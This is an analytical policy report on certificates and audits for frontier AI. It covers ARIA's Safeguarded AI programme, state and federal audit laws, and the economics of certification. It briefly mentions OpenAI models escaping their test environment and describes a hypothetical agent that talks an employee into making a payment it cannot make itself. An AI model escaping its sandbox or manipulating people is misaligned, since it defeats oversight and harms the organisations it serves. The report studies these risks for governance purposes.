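The largest project in this area is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British research agency. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI take on important tasks, such as running an electricity grid, only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The plan was a practical version of guaranteed safe AI. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

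The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems to use them, and applications. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning competition just before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a special team to develop the necessary abilities, because he expected many of them "to come online soon by default". The £18 million for this work went to the mathematical tools instead.

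ARIA later also dropped a planned competition for applications in physical systems. The work was meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and progress had proved that assumption wrong.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, set out a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she adds a political reason for the change: countries are now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme therefore concentrates on helping society withstand powerful AI, starting with cybersecurity. It pays for tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and hardware designs with proofs, and for teams that build security-critical components or try to break them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration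 was a firewall with a proof, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. In an earlier American programme, software with formal proofs, including the seL4 kernel, withstood professional attackers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Ammann expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper.

The new plan requires less from AI developers. A gatekeeper protects people only from models whose owners agree to use it, but a water company can install a formally verified firewall without anyone's permission, and the firewall also works against stolen models and human attackers. In terms of the harm claim, ARIA has largely moved from proving that an agent won't break into a system to proving that the system will keep intruders out. But a firewall protects only the systems behind it, and a great many systems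 need protection.

Ammann's plan includes research directly useful for audits, on how organisations can share a proof so that a regulator who didn't produce it can tell that it is about the right system, if necessary without seeing confidential details.

### What an auditor could learn

Certificates for actions avoid some of the hardest problems with certifying a model. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights or a fingerprint of them. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds if the developer fine-tunes the model, rounds its weights or replaces it. The auditor examines the rules and the gate once, and again only when one of them changes.

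However, the guarantee covers only what passes through the gate, so it doesn't apply to a copy of the model that runs elsewhere, such as an internal test version or a stolen one. The auditor therefore has to check whether the agent can bypass the gate, though this is at least a question about ordinary software. Such a bypass was the problem when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment.

Exact rules exist for payments, document access, file deletion, tax, and mathematical research that ends in a Lean proof. For an AI that runs experiments, a gate can limit computing time or block internet access, but it can't check whether the experiments were fair or whether the AI left out conflicting results.

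Advice is even harder to certify. A gate can stop a medical chatbot from ordering a drug that isn't on an approved list, but it has no exact rule to apply if the chatbot only recommends the drug. Persuasion can also undo a guarantee about actions. For example, an agent that can't make payments itself could email the finance department and talk an employee into making one. The gate would allow the email if the address was approved.

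## Who would demand certificates, who would pay and what developers would gain

The seventh premise is that someone has a reason to ask for certificates and developers have a reason to supply them. The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States require documents and, in Illinois, an audit by people, but none requires a certificate that a program can check. Buyers could still make certificates worthwhile, but probably only for claims that take little computation to prove, such as which model answered a question.

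### What outside checks the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those that earn more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, these companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments that states how far outsiders took part, though the law does not require them to involve any.

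New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. As introduced, the New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither state's final law requires this.

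Illinois became the first state to require audits of large AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its internal controls and report whether it has "substantially complied" with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

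In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". The laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Running a proof checker on a file doesn't obviously fit that definition, so a hospital could probably check a certificate without registering, but a developer couldn't present the certificate as its audit.

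Congress is considering a stricter system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether the framework is good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. An OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But progress in Congress is slow. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by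 mid-September.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce any serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine these models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that developers following the code should give outside evaluators free access. The Act lets most providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as deciding on loans, assess those systems themselves, although Fortune mentions an external assessment for such uses.

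The institute in Fortune's headline is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, and level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

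| Rules | Outside check | What a certificate could support | What people have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The Commission may examine a model; the code calls for outside evaluators | The amount of computation in training; reported test scores | Whether the developer has found and reduced the serious risks |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None required | Reported test scores | Whether the framework suits the risks |
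| Illinois's Act | Yearly audit from 2028 | Reported test scores; that the tested model is the one in use | "Substantial" compliance; internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yearly audit; continuous assessment of the largest developers | The same as in Illinois | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| AVERI's levels (voluntary) | Audits of increasing depth | That nobody swapped the model, the training data or the results | The company's practices as a whole, including security and staff |

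Certificates are probably best suited to the limit on training computation, which determines who has to obey these rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that regulators currently rely on developers to report how much computation they used. The European limit is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. A certificate would have to cover more than the main training run, because the American laws also count later fine-tuning. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. A certificate for the first run alone would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that the model is below the American limit.

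Certificates could also help developers defend themselves under SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had proved its published test scores would have good evidence against an accusation that it had made them up.

The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. A program that reads such a summary can compare a score with a threshold, but it can't check whether the score is true. A regulator could fix this for some scores by requiring a proof with the score.

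Certificates would help much less with the FRONTIER Act's central question of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To state that as a formula, someone would have to put numbers on the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic and on the value of benefits such as faster drug research. That is harder than formalizing the harm claim about break-ins, which at least doesn't have to be weighed against anything else.

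### Developers write most of their own rules

In proof-carrying code, the consumer writes the safety policy and the producer has to meet it. Under AI safety laws, the developer largely writes its own policy. SB 53 lists ten topics for a developer's framework to cover, such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but lets the developer set those thresholds. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act checks the developer against its own document, although the government would set minimum requirements for the document's contents.

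If packet filter developers had been free to write the policy, one could have chosen "this filter reads only addresses below 2^64". Every address on the machine is below 2^64, so the proof would be short and valid but worthless.

An AI developer could do much the same thing without lying. Suppose it writes 200 questions about making dangerous viruses, and under its framework a model counts as dangerous if it answers at least 80% of them. Its new model answers 148, or 74%. The developer commits to the weights, proves the score without revealing the weights, and publishes a certificate that anyone can check and find correct.

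But the developer chose the questions. It may have set the limit at 80% because its previous model scored 70%, and it may have run the test without the web search that customers get. If the next model scores 84%, the developer can raise the limit to 90%, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A regulator might argue that advertising such a certificate as proof of safety is misleading, but the case would be difficult because the score is true.

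Several other parties could write the policy:

- **Lawmakers** could put tests and limits in the law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for not doing so, because models and good practice change.
- **A regulator** could set them and update them. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. New York has already given its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act.
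- **A standards body** could publish them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of one of the September laws, SB 813, which would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the final law instead asks a state agency to convene working groups.
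- **Licensed verifiers** could each propose their own tests, as under the FRONTIER Act.
- **Large buyers** could write them into contracts.

When verifiers compete, a developer may hire whichever one has the easiest tests. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act revokes a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but for catastrophic risks, evidence of inadequate protection might come very late.

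A regulator or standards body seems better suited to writing policies for certificates. It can publish one exact wording, so that certificates from different developers are comparable, and leave the choice of secret test questions to the verifier. It also solves the problem of who pays for the writing. Suppose a good specification costs $2 million to write and would save each of 1,000 hospitals $10,000. Together they would save $10 million, but no hospital has a reason to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

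An independent author would still have to decide what to measure, and could choose a poor test by mistake even with no reason to choose an easy one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, and that people disagree about the key risks and how they might arise.

### How silence could lower a developer's price

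Certificates might spread even if no law required them, provided buyers became suspicious of developers who had none. The economic argument for this starts with George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which explains how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality.

Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A model of quality q costs q to supply and is worth 1.5q to a buyer, who can't see q. At a price of 60, only developers whose models have a quality of 60 or less will sell. The average quality of those models is 30, which is worth 45 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 60. The same happens at every other price, so no models are sold, even though every sale could have left both sides better off.

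The market for AI models is booming because customers can judge much of a model's quality by using it. Akerlof's argument applies to what they can't see, such as whether the provider switches to a cheaper model at busy times. A provider that switches has lower costs and can undercut an honest one.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that cheap proof can solve the problem. Suppose the models already exist, so developers will accept any price, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. Without proof, every model sells for 50. If proof is free, developers with a quality above 50 will provide it. The average quality of the rest is then 25, so those above 25 also provide proof. This continues until buyers assume that a developer without proof has the worst possible model.

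A certificate that costs money stops this process partway. Let c be the cost and t the quality at which a developer is indifferent between certifying and not certifying. Models without certificates have qualities from 0 to t, so they sell for t/2. A developer at the threshold gets t − c with a certificate and t/2 without one, and these are equal when t = 2c.

| Cost of a certificate | Quality above which developers certify | Price of a silent model | Share of developers who certify |
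| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | All |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 40% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | None |

If a certificate costs 50, the developer of even a perfect model would earn only 100 − 50 = 50 by certifying it, the same as without a certificate. So no developer certifies, and buyers learn nothing from a missing certificate.

Certificates can leave developers as a group worse off. If a certificate costs 10, a developer with a quality of 90 earns 80, compared with 50 if certificates didn't exist. A developer with a quality of 40 also buys one, because it would earn only 10 without it, but it ends up with 30 instead of 50. Only developers with a quality above 60 gain. Average income falls from 50 to 42 because developers spend an average of 8 each on certificates. Most developers could therefore reasonably oppose certificates, even though most would buy one if they existed.

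This calculation leaves out the main social benefit, which is that developers might make better models if buyers could see the difference. That gives governments a reason to support certificates even when most developers don't.

Real buyers are also less suspicious than the ones in the theory. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressing in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Before, every low-fat dressing he looked at had a label, but most of the fattier ones didn't, and people bought them anyway. The fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market once they had to carry labels. Labels cost almost nothing to print, so cost can't explain why so many dressings had none.

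A missing certificate is suspicious only if buyers know that the developer could have supplied one at a reasonable cost. Nobody can certify the harm claim, so a developer who doesn't certify it reveals nothing. The same is true of the training claim for frontier models, at least until someone builds a working system. The identity claim is the most promising, because hardware attestation adds little or no cost and a provider can prove a random sample of answers with a few GPUs. If several large providers offered this, customers would soon ask the others why they didn't.

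At FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times, a full proof of an answer that costs one cent to produce would cost 70 to 95 cents. A hospital might pay that for advice on a difficult diagnosis, but not for every discharge letter. A provider could instead prove a random sample of 300 such answers a day for about $300 a day, which it could absorb without raising its prices noticeably.

### What the simple model leaves out

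In the example, quality is a single number that the certificate fully reveals, but a real certificate covers one aspect of a model. Rewarding that aspect may draw effort away from the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

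Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some make the model refuse dangerous requests, which a certified test can measure, and the others monitor the company's internal agents, which no certificate covers. Each extra engineer on a task helps less than the one before, so assume the benefit of each task is the square root of the number of engineers on it. With five on each task, the total benefit is √5 + √5, or about 4.5. If buyers reward only the certified score and the developer moves all ten to refusals, the total falls to √10, or about 3.2. The certified score would rise, but the company would be about 30% less safe by this measure.

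Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be better to weaken rewards for measurable work than to let them crowd out other work. This is an argument against large legal or commercial rewards for certified test scores unless auditors also examine the uncertified work. Rewarding developers for certifying which model they serve causes less trouble, since serving the right model doesn't take safety engineers away from much other work.

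Fixed costs favour large companies. A developer has to adapt its software to a proof system and hire people who understand it, however few customers it has. A cost of $1 million is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and 2% for one that takes in $50 million, the two revenue limits in the FRONTIER Act. Shared tools such as the open-source FlashProve reduce this difference. Developers that publish their weights also have an advantage, because outsiders can rerun their tests without any cryptography.

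Lawyers may advise a developer not to certify anything, because a certificate is an exact, permanent statement that a customer who suffers a loss can quote in court. If a developer proves that its model refused 490 of 500 requests for help with a crime, it also proves that it knew about ten failures. A vague blog post about "industry-leading safeguards" is much harder to use against it. Certificates may also lead a buyer, such as a hospital, to stop making its own checks, including checks on things a valid certificate doesn't cover.

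Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than computing a proof. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day more than the old one until a rival catches up on a known date. Waiting ten days for a proof would lose the developer $100 million, while the proof might cost only $300,000. Supplying the proof after release avoids most of this loss, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know that a model is safe before anyone uses it.

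### What a developer would get in return

A certificate can protect information that an audit would expose. Both the Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act give auditors access to the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Developers may forbid auditors to take notes or copies and make them read everything on site, but auditors can still remember what they read. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs to resolve the conflict they see between the openness that laws require and the need to protect models and data. These proofs may work for narrow claims such as a test score, but an auditor would still need interviews and internal records to assess how the company is run.

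Zero-knowledge proofs could also make redacted reports more useful. The developer could publish proofs that some of the redacted measurements are below stated limits.

A checker gives the same answer no matter who pays for it. This matters because the developer pays the auditor in every American scheme that requires an audit. The rules bar each from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor who writes a harsh report may not get next year's contract. The Transparency Coalition recalls Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed when Enron's fraud came out. That risk hadn't stopped Andersen from approving Enron's books. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether verifiers remain independent.

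Certificates would reduce this dependence only for the claims they cover. An auditor who wanted to please a client could still choose easy claims to certify and report that every certificate was valid.

Lawmakers could offer legal protection in return for certificates. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a designated body had certified their models. The final law has only a voluntary framework for verifiers, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. A June draft of the federal bill protected verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours (protection from legal action for people who meet certain conditions) for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. They warn against creating a gap in which nobody is liable.

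Broad legal protection for developers would be a mistake while they write their own policies. A developer could certify the 74% score from its own virus test and then be safe from claims by people the model had helped to harm. A narrower rule could make more sense. A court could accept a developer's certificate as settling which model answered a customer, but leave open whether the answer was negligent.

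Governments can also create demand by buying only from developers who supply certificates. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence. States could still set such requirements if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers but let them set rules for their own purchases. California, for example, could still refuse to buy uncertified models for its hospitals.

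An insurer that covers mistakes by a hospital's AI would also want to know that the hospital is using the model on which the insurer based the premium. It could offer a discount for an identity certificate if the saving in claims justified it. For now, insurers are asking governments to decide which AI risks policies may exclude, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly.

Rival governments would have the strongest reason to demand proofs, since neither would simply trust the other's auditors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare AI agreements with weapons treaties. The nuclear and chemical agreements have inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. They argue that a method for checking AI training has to exist before governments start negotiating. But a working method wouldn't give a government a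 reason to sign.

### The Common Criteria precedent

Since the 1990s, software vendors have been able to earn official credit for using formal methods under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to examine its product, and a government body certifies the result at one of seven levels. Most ordinary products aim no higher than level 4, where the laboratory reviews the design and tests the product. Level 7 also requires formal proofs about the design.

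Procurement created much of the demand. From July 2002, American policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, and vendors of firewalls, operating systems and smart cards got certificates to sell to governments. Thousands of products now have one, but buyers rarely insisted on a proof, and very few products have reached level 7. The best-known of these are data diodes, simple devices that let data flow in only one direction.

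High levels were expensive. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, quoted an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for level 6, which would have been $87 million for their 8,700-line kernel. Their own proof took about 20 person-years, including building tools, and they estimated that a similar kernel would take about six. Their proof also covered the code itself, the part of their work that went furthest beyond ordinary testing. The standard gave no extra credit for this because even level 7 doesn't require it.

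The best-known dispute was about the policy behind the level 4 certificate that Microsoft's Windows 2000 received in 2002. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the security requirements assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. The certificate was correct, but it was little evidence that a computer connected to the internet was secure. The US National Security Agency, not Microsoft, had written the requirements on behalf of government buyers, so having the consumer write the policy doesn't guarantee a useful one.

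It isn't clear how much the certificates improved security. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the American programme lacked adequate measures of its effectiveness. The United States later stopped treating a higher level as the goal. It now publishes a detailed profile for each type of product, such as a firewall, and vendors have to meet that profile exactly. In 2014 the countries in the scheme agreed that in most cases they would no longer automatically recognise one another's certificates above level 2, which made a high level less valuable to vendors selling abroad.

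AVERI's four levels could have the same problem if buyers compare the level numbers without checking what the auditor examined. The later American approach looks more useful for certificates. A health department could publish one profile for the identity claim and require it in every contract for a medical model. The profile would cover the weights, the hidden prompt and the number of answers to sample each day. The provider would know what to prove, and each hospital could run the same checker.
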